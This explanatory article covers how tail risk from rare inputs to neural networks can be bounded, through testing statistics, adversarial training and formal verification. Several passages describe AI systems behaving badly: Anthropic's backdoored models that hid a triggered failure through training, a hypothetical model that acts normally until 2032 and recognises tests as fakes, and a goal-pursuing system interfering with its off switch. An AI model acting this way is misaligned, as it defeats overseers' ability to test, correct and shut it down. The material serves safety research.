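# Bounding the risk from rare inputs to neural networks: what deep learning, formal verification and other methods can certify

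## What it means to bound the risk from rare inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. An input, such as a photograph, a sensor reading or a passage of text, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by some of the weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear operation. The last layer produces the output. Neural networks recognise objects in pictures, help to steer vehicles and, as large language models, write the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

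A neural network can work well on nearly all inputs and still fail badly on a few that are so rare that testers miss them. Bounding the risk from rare inputs means showing that the probability of such a failure is below a stated number, such as one in a billion. This matters most where a single failure would be intolerable, or where a system handles so many inputs that one-in-a-billion events happen every week.

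### Average case and worst case

Engineers set the weights by training. A program runs the network on examples, computes a loss for each (a number that measures how wrong the output was) and adjusts the weights in small steps so as to reduce the average:

average loss = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example N) / N

Minimising an average produces good average-case performance, meaning good results on typical draws from the source of the training examples. It does very little to improve worst-case performance, which is the result on the single worst input in some set. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) starts from the observation that models that behave well on average can still produce highly undesirable outputs on very rare inputs.

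Suppose a kind of input comes up once in a billion draws. A training set of a million examples has about one chance in a thousand of containing it, and if it is absent, it has no effect on the weights. Even if training could average the loss over every possible input, and the loss on the rare one was a thousand times the ordinary loss, the average would rise by only one part in a million.

An average loss limits the tail a little. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative loss with a true average of a is at least L with probability at most a/L. If the average is 0.1 and a catastrophe has a loss of 100, the probability of a catastrophe is at most one in a thousand. With the same average, a bound of one in a billion would require a catastrophe loss of 100 million. The bound also requires knowing the true average, including the contribution of events that no sample contains.

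The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, also notes in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that a system typically spends far more time in use than in training. It could therefore misbehave with a constant probability low enough that nothing goes wrong during training but high enough that something eventually goes wrong in use. Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a guarantee assumes and the inputs met in use, can make rare failures more common.

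### The quantity at issue

Wu and Hilton and the Alignment Research Center write the probability in the same way:

tail risk = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x comes from D

M is the trained network, with its weights fixed, and M(x) is its output on the input x. D is the stated input distribution. C is the catastrophe detector, a function that returns 1 if an output counts as a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is the probability that the network's output on one input drawn from D counts as a catastrophe.

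The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with an imagined engineering assistant. Here x is a description of a project, M(x) is the action that the assistant suggests, and C returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm. The Center reserves the word "catastrophe" for something that must never happen in the real world, and would not count a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. The same formula applies whatever C checks for. In their experiments, Wu and Hilton use a C that checks whether a language model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is one particular token. Building a C that recognises real catastrophes is much harder.

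D is just as open. It could describe ordinary users' messages, random strings of text, or the output of a red team, a group of people or programs that tries to provoke failures. The Alignment Research Center suggests treating a red team this way, as a process with some small probability of success, even when it has never found a failure.

M(x) may itself be random. Chatbots usually pick each token by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get different answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 openly harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests, and used another model to judge the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random draws, it gave at least one harmful answer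 to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These results show that testing only one answer per input can miss most of the inputs on which a model sometimes fails. They are not failure rates for ordinary traffic, since every request was harmful. When a model's output is random, the probability in the formula has to cover the draw of the output as well as the draw of x.

### Guarantees, bounds and estimates

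Claims about tail risk come in three strengths, and much confusion comes from taking one for another.

A deterministic guarantee establishes that C(M(x)) = 0 for every input x in a stated set S. The argument behind it is a certificate, which other people can check. If D yields an input outside S with probability q, the tail risk is at most q, so it is zero when D only yields inputs from S. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs even slightly outside S, so its value depends on how much of D's probability lies in S.

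A statistical bound has a confidence level. "At most one in a million, at 95% confidence" means that the method used to compute the bound, if repeated many times, would give a figure at or above the true tail risk at least 95% of the time. The bound applies to inputs drawn at random from D, not to any particular input. A network can meet a very low bound and still fail every time someone enters a particular input that its owners already know about.

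An estimate is a best guess, and the true risk may be much higher. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives an example for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling, which draws inputs from a source where failures are common and then reweights them, is correct on average in principle, but here it often returned an estimate of zero because it found no triggering input. The paper also considers a method that uses the network's internal activity and avoids the zeros, but it treats parts of that activity as independent when they may not be, which can bias the answer. Estimates like these may still help a developer compare two models, but they cannot guarantee that the risk is below some figure.

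### What testing without a failure shows

The simplest way to get a statistical bound is to test. Suppose that testers draw n inputs independently from D, run the network on each, and see no failure. If the tail risk is p, the network passes one trial with probability 1 − p and all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely such a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

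(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

In *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, Cook (2010) simplifies the equation by taking logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100 trials, the exact bound is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%; for larger n, the difference hardly matters. A bound of one in a billion therefore needs about three billion independent trials with no failures.

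The rule has long been used in medicine, where people may be tempted to call a treatment safe because nobody in the trial was harmed. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons and took it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Drug regulators use it too, and their experience shows why a bound is a poor estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance applies 3/n to side effects that never appeared in the trials, which can make them look more common than they are. Similarly, three billion trials without a failure are consistent with a tail risk of one in a billion, but also with a tail risk of zero.

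The test is also hard to pass. If the true failure rate is one in a billion, three billion trials will contain three failures on average, and the network has only a 5% chance of passing with no failures. To have an even chance of passing, its failure rate must be less than a quarter of the bound that the test is meant to establish.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue for a Bayesian treatment, which combines the test result with prior beliefs about p. They warn that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions. A uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely, again gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, gives about 1.9/n, which is still the same order of magnitude. An informative prior could lower the bound further, but someone would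 have to defend it, and for a neural network that requires evidence about p from somewhere other than the clean run.

The rule also has conditions that are easy to break. The draws must be independent, and a billion slight variations on one prompt are not. A retrained network is a new M, so strictly the count starts again. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who find zero events to ask how thorough the detection methods were. If C catches only half of the real failures, the bound on real failures doubles to about 6/n.

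### One in a billion, at scale

An invented example shows why anyone would want such small numbers. OpenAI told reporters on December 2, 2026 that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If each of them sends ten messages a week, the total is 12 billion a week, or about 1.7 billion a day. The ten is an assumption with no source, but the total fits the statement by Angell and colleagues that people query language models billions of times a day. If the failure rate is one in a billion, the expected number of failures is 12 a week, and the chance of a week without any is about one in 160,000.

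Angell and colleagues do a similar calculation with smaller numbers. A million queries a day and a failure rate of one in a million give an average of one harmful output a day. Their footnote confuses this average with the probability of at least one failure in a day, which is about 63% on those numbers. The two are approximately equal only when the expected number of failures is well below one.

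Applied to the invented traffic, the rule of three gives the following.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week at that rate, in 12 billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 36 million |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 36,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 36 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 12 |
| 36 billion | 1 in 12 billion | 1 |

Even the last row is far too weak for a true catastrophe. Suppose the operator wants at most a 5% chance of any failure in N uses. The failure rate must then be no higher than about 0.05/N, and showing this takes 3 ÷ (0.05/N) = 60N trials, or sixty trials for every use. For a year of the invented traffic, that is about 37 trillion trials.

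Billions of trials are possible when the network is tiny. Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each combination of eight input distributions and three models, which had one, two and four layers. This gave them true values to check their estimates against. On a large system, three billion trials at one second each would take 95 years of machine time, not including running a detector on the outputs.

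### Four ways to do better than testing

The reasoning so far treats the network as a black box, and n independent trials without a failure cannot by themselves give a bound much better than 3/n. Four families of methods use additional information. Formal verification uses the weights to try to prove that no input in a stated set leads to a forbidden output. Certified robustness computes a distance around a given input within which the network's answer cannot change. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that differ from the training data, so that the system can decline to answer them or hand them to a person. Low-probability estimation measures the tail risk directly, either by steering the sampling towards failures or by calculating from the weights how often they should occur, but it usually gives an estimate without a bound.

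## The case that deep learning adds no tools

In ordinary deep learning practice, engineers collect examples, train a network on them, test it and train it again on whatever went wrong. Repeating this process enough times may make the network's tail risk very small, but sceptics claim that the process cannot show that the risk is small.

Take a network M, an input distribution D and a catastrophe detector C. After n clean trials, black-box testing gives an upper bound of about 3/n on Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for x drawn from D. The claim is that no amount of training, retraining or searching for failures justifies a tighter bound, and that getting one requires another method, such as a proof.

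Several writers have made complaints that sound similar to the sceptical claim but concern how often networks fail. The blogger alyssavance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, put the best image models of the time at about 99.9% reliability on MNIST, an easy test of reading handwritten digits. That error rate, one in a thousand, is a million times higher than one in a billion. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) argues that image classifiers and speech recognisers fail orders of magnitude more often than the systems that regulators usually certify for critical uses, even on inputs from the same source as the training data. Performance also falls gradually as inputs become less familiar, so there is no clear point at which to stop trusting the network. Better networks can make these complaints out of date, but the sceptical claim would hold even for a network that never failed,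 if nobody could show that it never would.

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, come closer to it. They argue that regulators can approve a car after a few crash tests because mechanics connects those tests to crashes that nobody has staged. Force is mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at any lower speed. Deep learning has no such theory. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator who tests a talking toy on six requests, some dangerous and some harmless, where every dangerous one happens to contain the word "help". A model that refuses any request containing "help" passes the test, but then answers a child who asks for bomb-making instructions without using the word. Some real models have learned a similar shortcut, answering "yes" to any question that contained the phrase "Do you see a".

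They go too far when they conclude from this that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour. A benchmark of n independent draws from D bounds the failure rate on D whatever the network's inner workings, and the rule of three needs no causal theory. Such a theory can extend a result to untested conditions, for example from one speed to all lower speeds. Without one, the bound stays near 3/n and applies only to D.

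### Additional to what?

Testing ordinary software is hard for the same reason. In classic work from 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, considered failure rates of about one in a billion per hour, which aviation authorities ask of systems whose failure could bring down an aircraft. By the rule of three, showing such a rate takes three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine.

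Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If two versions each fail with probability 1 in 100,000 in a given hour, and do so independently, both fail together with probability 1 in 10 billion. But different programmers may make mistakes on the same hard cases, and no feasible experiment can confirm independence at rates this low. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that other evidence, such as a good record with earlier programs, falls far short of making up for what experiments can't show.

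Testing works no worse for a network than for a conventional program, but the program also has structure. Reviewers can read the code and see which conditions lead to which action, and written requirements state what each part must do. Engineers can also check the parts one at a time and add up the bounds on their failure probabilities. If each of a program's ten parts fails with probability at most 1 in 10 billion, the chance that any of them fails is at most 1 in a billion, whether or not the failures are independent. Some parts are small enough to test completely. A routine whose only input is a 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer can try them all.

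A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has about 10^2466 possible values, which is too many to test. An engineer can run one layer of the network separately, but nobody has written requirements for a single layer, so the engineer has no standard to check its output against. The code that runs the network is short and readable, but it shows almost nothing about what the network will do, because that depends on the weights.

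Other fields of engineering rely on estimates of risk rather than guarantees. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that a bridge's probability of failure is always an estimate, which engineers mostly derive from how earlier structures have fared. A new kind of AI system has no such record. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposes that nobody should accept for AI safety what would not be good enough for a completely new bridge design. Engineers designing such a bridge would rely on mechanics, which is the kind of theory that Stanovsky and colleagues find missing.

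People disagree about how much ordinary software depends on its structure. In the comments under his post *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, Wentworth guessed that people "basically never" get highly reliable complex software by starting with a buggy program and fixing problems as they come up. He thought they instead use complete test coverage, formal specifications, proofs and tests designed to break the system. A commenter replied that the big technology companies build extremely complex software by fixing bugs as they go. Wentworth agreed, and added that their software is full of bugs, which is tolerable because the bugs rarely kill anyone. If he is right, the software industry's experience with this method provides little evidence about systems in which a single failure would be intolerable.

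### Why a better objective leads back to search

One argument for the sceptical claim is that the training objective is an average loss, which barely changes when the network fails on a kind of input that comes up once in a billion draws.

Engineers can make a rare failure count for more in the average loss, but only if the data contains an example of it. If the failure has probability p, multiplying its loss by 1/p gives it as much weight as everything else combined. This is mathematically sound, and engineers already do it with moderately rare examples. But a failure with no examples in the data adds zero to the average, however large the multiplier.

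So someone has to find the failure first. It might appear in use, and engineers then fix it, or an adversary might search for it before release.

### Fixing failures as they appear

*What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues against waiting for failures to turn up, using the example of a fire insurance company that takes in $2.5 million a month. The company pays out $5 million in claims about once a year and $25 million about once a decade. More generally, it pays around N million dollars every N^1.5 months. After each big fire, it finds a way to prevent that sort of fire in future. Within a few decades, the yearly and ten-yearly fires have almost disappeared, and the total number of fires has fallen by 95%. According to Wentworth, the company's expected profit is still minus infinity, as it was at the start, because the expected losses came from the very largest fires and the company has prevented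 none of those.

The numbers in the story do not bear this out on their most natural reading. Suppose that the claims in a month exceed x million dollars with probability x^(−1.5), for x above 1. The expected monthly cost, in millions, is then

1 + ∫ x^(−1.5) dx (from 1 to infinity) = 1 + 2 = 3

The company's average loss is finite, at half a million dollars a month. Months with claims above $25 million account for only 3/√25 = $0.6 million of the average monthly cost. Once the company has prevented all the smaller claims, it makes money on average, so fixing problems as they come up has worked.

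The expected bill is infinite only if the chance of a bill above x falls no faster than 1/x. Wentworth seems to have used 1.5 as the exponent of the probability density, which does give an infinite expectation. With a tail that heavy, removing every fire below any fixed size leaves the expectation infinite, as he says. But bills above $25 million would then be almost half as common as bills above $5 million, and in the story they are about a tenth as common. The argument is therefore sound for some tails and wrong for others, and nobody knows the exponent for a new AI system.

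A commenter raised a different objection, that real losses have a ceiling. If every building the company insured burned down, it might owe $10 billion, and under the story's rule a loss that large happens once in 83,000 years. Wentworth agreed that most long tails have such limits, but he made an exception for threats to human survival. His main argument depends on the number of different ways to fail.

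Wentworth's example is a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a new kind of problem. He counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where something can go wrong. This counts the same six subsystems many times in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct sets of six, which is still far more than anyone could patch. If 30% of the problems are like this, he says, engineers could spend millions of hours on them and barely reduce their number.

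The commenter answered that such failures are numerous without being likely. When cars that are safe on 99% of trips go wrong, the cause is more often something like mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. What counts is how the total risk divides among the ways to fail:

p = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K

If K is 1.2 billion and all the terms are equal, a thousand fixes remove less than a millionth of the risk. But they could remove most of it if a few hundred terms make up nearly all of p.

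A patch to a conventional program usually changes what happens in one place. Training a neural network on a failure changes weights that the network also uses for other inputs, so one example can repair a whole family of failures, or cause new ones. This is an advantage over patching, because a billion failures may not need a billion separate repairs. But engineers can only measure how far a repair has spread by trying more inputs, and nobody has thought to try the corner cases that matter most.

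### Searching for failures before release

Deliberate search has a similar problem. Suppose an adversary needs 2^N seconds to find the Nth failure. The twentieth takes 12 days, the thirtieth 34 years, and the fortieth about 35,000 years. A thousand computers searching in parallel would find only ten more failures in the same time. The world is also more complex than any training procedure, and can produce failures that the search would never reach. A failure that is hard to find by searching need not be rare in use, because it may depend on an everyday circumstance that the adversary could not imitate.

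The Alignment Research Center argues that existing techniques look for inputs on which a system behaves catastrophically, but that the space of inputs may be too large to search thoroughly enough.

However, networks are unusually easy to search for failures. The owner of a network can run it a billion times without wearing it out, replay a failure exactly by fixing the random draws, and inspect every weight. A car maker, by contrast, has to wreck cars to learn how they crash, and no two wrecks are quite alike. The owner of a network can also compute gradients, which show how much the output would change for a small change in each number of the input. If the input has a million numbers, testing them one at a time takes about a million runs. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, gets all million answers with the computation of a few runs. The owner can then move the input in the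 direction that most increases the chance of failure, and repeat.

Deep learning has tools for finding failures, but the stronger form of the sceptical claim is that these tools give only lower bounds on the worst loss. If a search finds an input x in a set S, the worst loss in S is at least the loss on x. Searching harder can only raise this lower bound. A guarantee needs an upper bound, and a search that finds no failures doesn't supply one.

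A search that finds no failures would be more informative if we knew how likely it was to find a failure that exists. Suppose the prior chance that a failure exists is 50%. If the search finds existing failures 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 0.025/0.525, or about 5%. If it finds them only half the time, the chance falls only to a third. We don't know the search's detection rate for failures that nobody has seen yet.

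### The Redwood Research experiment

Adversarial training means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training the model on them. Redwood Research tried it with this kind of reliability as the explicit goal in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). A language model was given three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, which was not supposed to introduce a physical injury to any character. A second model, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence for injury, and the system discarded those that scored above a threshold. An injury that got past the classifier represented a catastrophe.

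The classifier was small even for its day, with 304 million weights. Its first training set held 166,210 labelled passages of fan fiction, about 10% of them injurious. Three rounds of attack followed:

- Contractors wrote passages that they judged injurious but that the classifier scored below 5%. This gave 1,492 training examples.
- The language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. This gave 12,514.
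- Contractors rewrote passages with the help of a software tool, which gave 4,904. The tool used gradients to highlight the words with the most influence on the score, and suggested replacement words in order of how far they would lower it.

In each round, Ziegler and colleagues removed one original passage for every new one they added, so that any improvement would come from better data rather than more data. They also counted injurious examples up to five times during training, a mild case of the reweighting described above.

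| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random test set | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

The tool clearly made attacks faster and the training clearly made them slower, although the 95% interval for the 44-minute figure is wide (31 to 67 minutes). Even so, a contractor with the tool could still find a failure in the final classifier in less than half an hour. If the Nth failure took 2^N seconds to find, removing a single failure would double the search time. That model isn't meant literally, but it shows that a doubled search time can reflect only a small improvement.

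The bottom row of the table shows that the classifier did very well on ordinary passages before any adversarial training, and that the training made no measurable difference there. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability to their strict threshold. They discarded any sentence that scored above about 0.2%, which also threw out roughly a quarter of harmless passages but didn't noticeably lower the quality of the stories. A task where refusals do more harm might not allow such a strict threshold.

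The test could not have shown much improvement either. With two misses in n injurious passages, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 6.3/n, or about 1 in 390 for the 2,447 injurious passages tested. Even getting that bound required contractors to label 100,033 passages at least twice each. The best and worst classifiers differed by one error, and Ziegler and colleagues say that random sampling is a very expensive way to measure classifiers this reliable.

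### Removed or only hidden

When attackers stop finding failures, the training may have removed the failures or moved them out of the attackers' reach. Redwood's results offer a little evidence for each possibility. Passages that fooled the final classifier mostly fooled the earlier ones too, which suggests that the training left old weaknesses in place more than it created new ones. The failures that contractors found also became less blatant. One researcher rated ten passages for each classifier without knowing which classifier each passage targeted. The worst for the first classifier involved the loss of a hand, while the worst for the last only implied that a character's father had died. But when the researchers themselves attacked the models with the same tool, they found failures involving direct injury, so the milder results partly reflected how the contractors searched.

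In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported a clear case in which training hid a failure. They built language models that misbehaved when a secret trigger appeared in the prompt, then trained them not to misbehave on other prompts that had provoked the same behaviour. The models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. Training can therefore reduce the number of failures found while leaving another failure untouched. Because the researchers planted this failure, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one like it.

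In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a failure that would be hard to expose, in which a model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Attackers can write "2032" in a prompt but cannot supply six years of news that hasn't happened yet, and a model that relied on such news would treat every attempt as a fake. Training it on the attempts might only make it better at detecting them. The failure has probability close to zero on today's inputs and close to one on inputs from some future day, so even a very low bound for today's D would not help.

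A more ordinary form of the same ambiguity arises with chatbots. Angell and colleagues credit recent alignment work with making harmful outputs much less likely, but warn that rare ones will still occur because people use the models so heavily. A lower rate is a success for many purposes, but it also means that testers find fewer failures, whether or not the worst ones are gone.

### Thresholds, generalisation and early warnings

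One commenter replied to the long-tail argument by suggesting that a product may not need every rare failure fixed, because it becomes valuable around some threshold failure rate. In the commenter's invented figures, a product might capture 1% of its potential market at a failure rate of 0.1%, half at 0.01%, and 99% at 0.001%. Early sales then pay for further improvement. Testing can confirm failure rates like these, since establishing a bound of 0.001% takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. This seems a good answer for the many uses where failures are damaging but tolerable, but not for those where the threshold is one in a billion.

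Testing can also fail when it leaves out part of the system. Another commenter recalls Knight Capital, a trading firm that deployed faulty software on August 1, 2012. By the commenter's account, a test component that generated random orders ended up connected to the real market. Staff needed about 45 minutes to fix the problem, and by then the firm was ruined. Testing the trading program alone would not have caught an error in how people installed it.

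The commenter who proposed thresholds expected AI systems to make dumb mistakes, some of them bad enough to kill people, but argued that human extinction is very hard to cause by accident, so an AI system would have to be trying to cause it. To succeed, the system would have to generalise well, meaning perform well in situations unlike those in its training, because it would have no earlier human extinction to learn from. The commenter concluded that a system that generalises that well should also handle rare situations well.

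The last step is the weak one, as the commenter recognised, because a system's abilities might generalise without its aims doing so. It could then handle a rare situation very competently for the wrong purpose. Wentworth argued that even a system with unlimited data and computing power, able to predict the whole physical world as well as possible, would still need someone to tell it what people want. He thinks that translating what people want for the system has its own long tail of corner cases. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah is more hopeful about translation errors. If they were the main danger, he would first try an undo button or an off switch. He doubts that this is enough, because a system pursuing a goal may interfere with the switch.

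Wentworth thought there was a strong chance that good prediction would lead to good aims in practice, but said that nobody has a model of when it would fail to. The commenter agreed that nobody can be confident, given what people know now. Generalisation is therefore a reason, and possibly a very good one, to expect a lower risk, but nobody in the exchange offered a way to derive a bound from it.

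A last reply is that if AI is heading toward a catastrophe, many smaller failures should come first, growing in size as systems become more capable, so people will have time to react. The counterargument is that current methods make failures less frequent without limiting how bad they can be, so a system that fails very rarely may have a large failure the first time.

Repairs could make this worse, as Wentworth's insurance company example suggests, because preventing the medium-sized fires also removes the warnings. Suppose that 99 of every 100 failures are small and one is catastrophic. On average, 99 small failures precede the first catastrophe, and there is a 1% chance that it comes without warning. If engineers then fix 95% of the small failures and none of the catastrophic ones, the average number of warnings falls to about five and the chance of no warning rises to about 17%, although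 the catastrophe is no more likely in any given year.

A commenter objected that small fires never gave warning of a supervolcano, so preventing them loses nothing. This is true where small and large failures have unrelated causes. Where they share causes, repairing a small failure may also make the large one less likely, and the early-warning reply is strongest. Telling these cases apart requires knowing why the network fails, which cannot be learned by counting failures.

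## How a verifier proves a property of a neural network

The main argument for formal verification is that a proof can cover every input in a region, however rare, while a test covers only one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, apply this argument to self-driving cars, avionics and medical diagnosis, where they consider ordinary testing fundamentally insufficient.

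A standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, then explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. If those encounters were drawn independently and none ended in failure, the rule of three would bound the failure rate at about two per million encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue that such testing cannot rule out faulty behaviour at inputs between the tested ones.

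A verifier is a program that tries to prove a stated property of a network or to find an input that violates it. Because it reads the network's weights, the limit of about 3/n on black-box testing doesn't apply.

### The verification problem

A verification problem consists of a network M, a set X of inputs and a condition ψ on the output. The property holds if

ψ(M(x)) is true for every x in X

Most verifiers look for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(M(x)) is false. By convention, the answer is SAT (short for "satisfiable") if a counterexample exists and UNSAT if none does, so UNSAT means the property holds. If ψ is true exactly when the catastrophe detector C returns 0, then UNSAT is a deterministic guarantee that C returns 0 for every x in X.

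Both X and ψ are usually linear inequalities. One property for ACAS Xu is that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Such properties are fairly easy to write when the inputs are distances, angles and speeds.

A much smaller network is enough to show how the methods work. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and computes

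s = x1 + x2
h1 = ReLU(s)
h2 = ReLU(s − 1)
y = h1 − h2

The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The property to prove is y ≤ 1.5.

A person can prove this by hand by considering two cases. If s is at most 1, then h2 = 0 and y = s, which is at most 1. If s is above 1, then y = s − (s − 1) = 1. The largest possible output is therefore 1, and the property holds with a margin. A verifier needs a procedure that also works for networks with thousands of units.

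### Why the cases double

A ReLU unit passes a value on unchanged when the value is positive (the unit is active) and outputs 0 when it is negative (the unit is inactive). The unit is linear in either state. If the state of every unit were known, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, and a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear inequalities, would find the worst output quickly.

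In the example, s is never negative, so h1 = s for every allowed input. The value entering h2 runs from −1 to 1, so h2 is undecided and a verifier has two cases to consider. Each further undecided unit doubles the number of cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, and if all of them were undecided there would be 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90.

Katz and colleagues argued that no method can avoid this growth in general, because the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

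Their proof turns a kind of logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or c", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU unit can evaluate a clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

For each clause in the puzzle, the network computes a value that is 1 if at least one letter in the clause is 1, and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values, and the verifier has to decide whether the sum can equal the number of clauses. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and these puzzles are NP-complete.

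Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, agreed with the conclusion but found gaps in the proof. Because a network accepts any number as an input, part of it has to force a, b and c to be close to 0 or 1, and the part meant to do this let other values through. They replaced it with |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which two ReLU units can compute and which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The original proof also treated the counterexample as the solution to be checked, without showing that it can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the list of active and inactive units, because fixing that list leaves only a linear program.

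Their repaired proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the undecided units, not from the infinitely many possible inputs. This makes the problem tractable when the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit. Without that limit, it is NP-hard even for a network with one layer of ReLU units and a single output. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends membership in NP to every piecewise-linear activation function.

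NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and engineers don't usually train networks that encode logic puzzles. When Katz and colleagues proved the "directly ahead" property for a particular setting of the speeds on 42 of the ACAS Xu networks, their verifier used 52,080 case splits in total, an average of 1,240 per network, which is a tiny fraction of 2^300.

### Exact methods

That verifier, Reluplex, solves satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) problems, which combine true-or-false choices with arithmetic. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm that keeps a trial value for every variable and repeatedly adjusts values that violate a linear constraint. Reluplex uses separate variables for each ReLU unit's input and output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function.

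To prove y ≤ 1.5 in the example, Reluplex would look for values with y > 1.5. It might try s = 2, h1 = 2 and h2 = 0. This gives y = 2, but h2 should be ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. Correcting h2 lowers y to 1, which is too small. After five repairs to the same unit, Reluplex instead splits the problem into two cases. If h2 is active, y = 1, and if h2 is inactive, y = s ≤ 1. Neither case allows y > 1.5, so the answer is UNSAT.

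Postponing the splits often makes most of them unnecessary. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units often settled the state of all the others. They also tried Gurobi, a commercial solver, on eight simple problems. It finished quickly whenever it could avoid splitting, but otherwise reached the four-hour time limit without an answer.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, got much better results from general-purpose solvers by describing the network more carefully. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that the value z entering a unit lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0. Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a, which is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, and replace h = ReLU(z) with

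h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u × a
h ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

For h2 in the example, z = s − 1, l = −1 and u = 1. Setting a = 1 forces h2 = s − 1, and setting a = 0 forces h2 = 0. The solver maximises y = s − h2 over both settings and gets 1. The unit h1 does not need a variable like a, because its state is already known.

The limits l and u strongly affect the running time. On a network that reads handwritten digits, Tjeng and colleagues computed the limits for small changes to one image at a time, and the solver examined an average of about two cases per image. When they instead used limits valid for all possible images, the average rose to about 650 cases, and the average time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. Much of the later progress in verification has come from computing better limits with little computation.

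### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic gets limits with the least computation. The verifier starts with the range of each input and works forward through the network. It calculates the upper limit of a weighted sum from the upper limit of each value with a positive weight and the lower limit of each value with a negative weight. For the lower limit it does the reverse. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with 0.

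In the example, s lies in [0, 2], h1 in [0, 2] and h2 in [0, 1]. The largest value of y = h1 − h2 combines the largest h1 with the smallest h2, and the smallest value does the opposite, so the result is

y lies in [−1, 2]

This interval contains every possible output, but its upper limit of 2 is too high to prove y ≤ 1.5. The calculation treats h1 and h2 as unrelated, although both depend on s. An output of 2 would need both s = 2, to make h1 large enough, and s ≤ 1, to make h2 zero.

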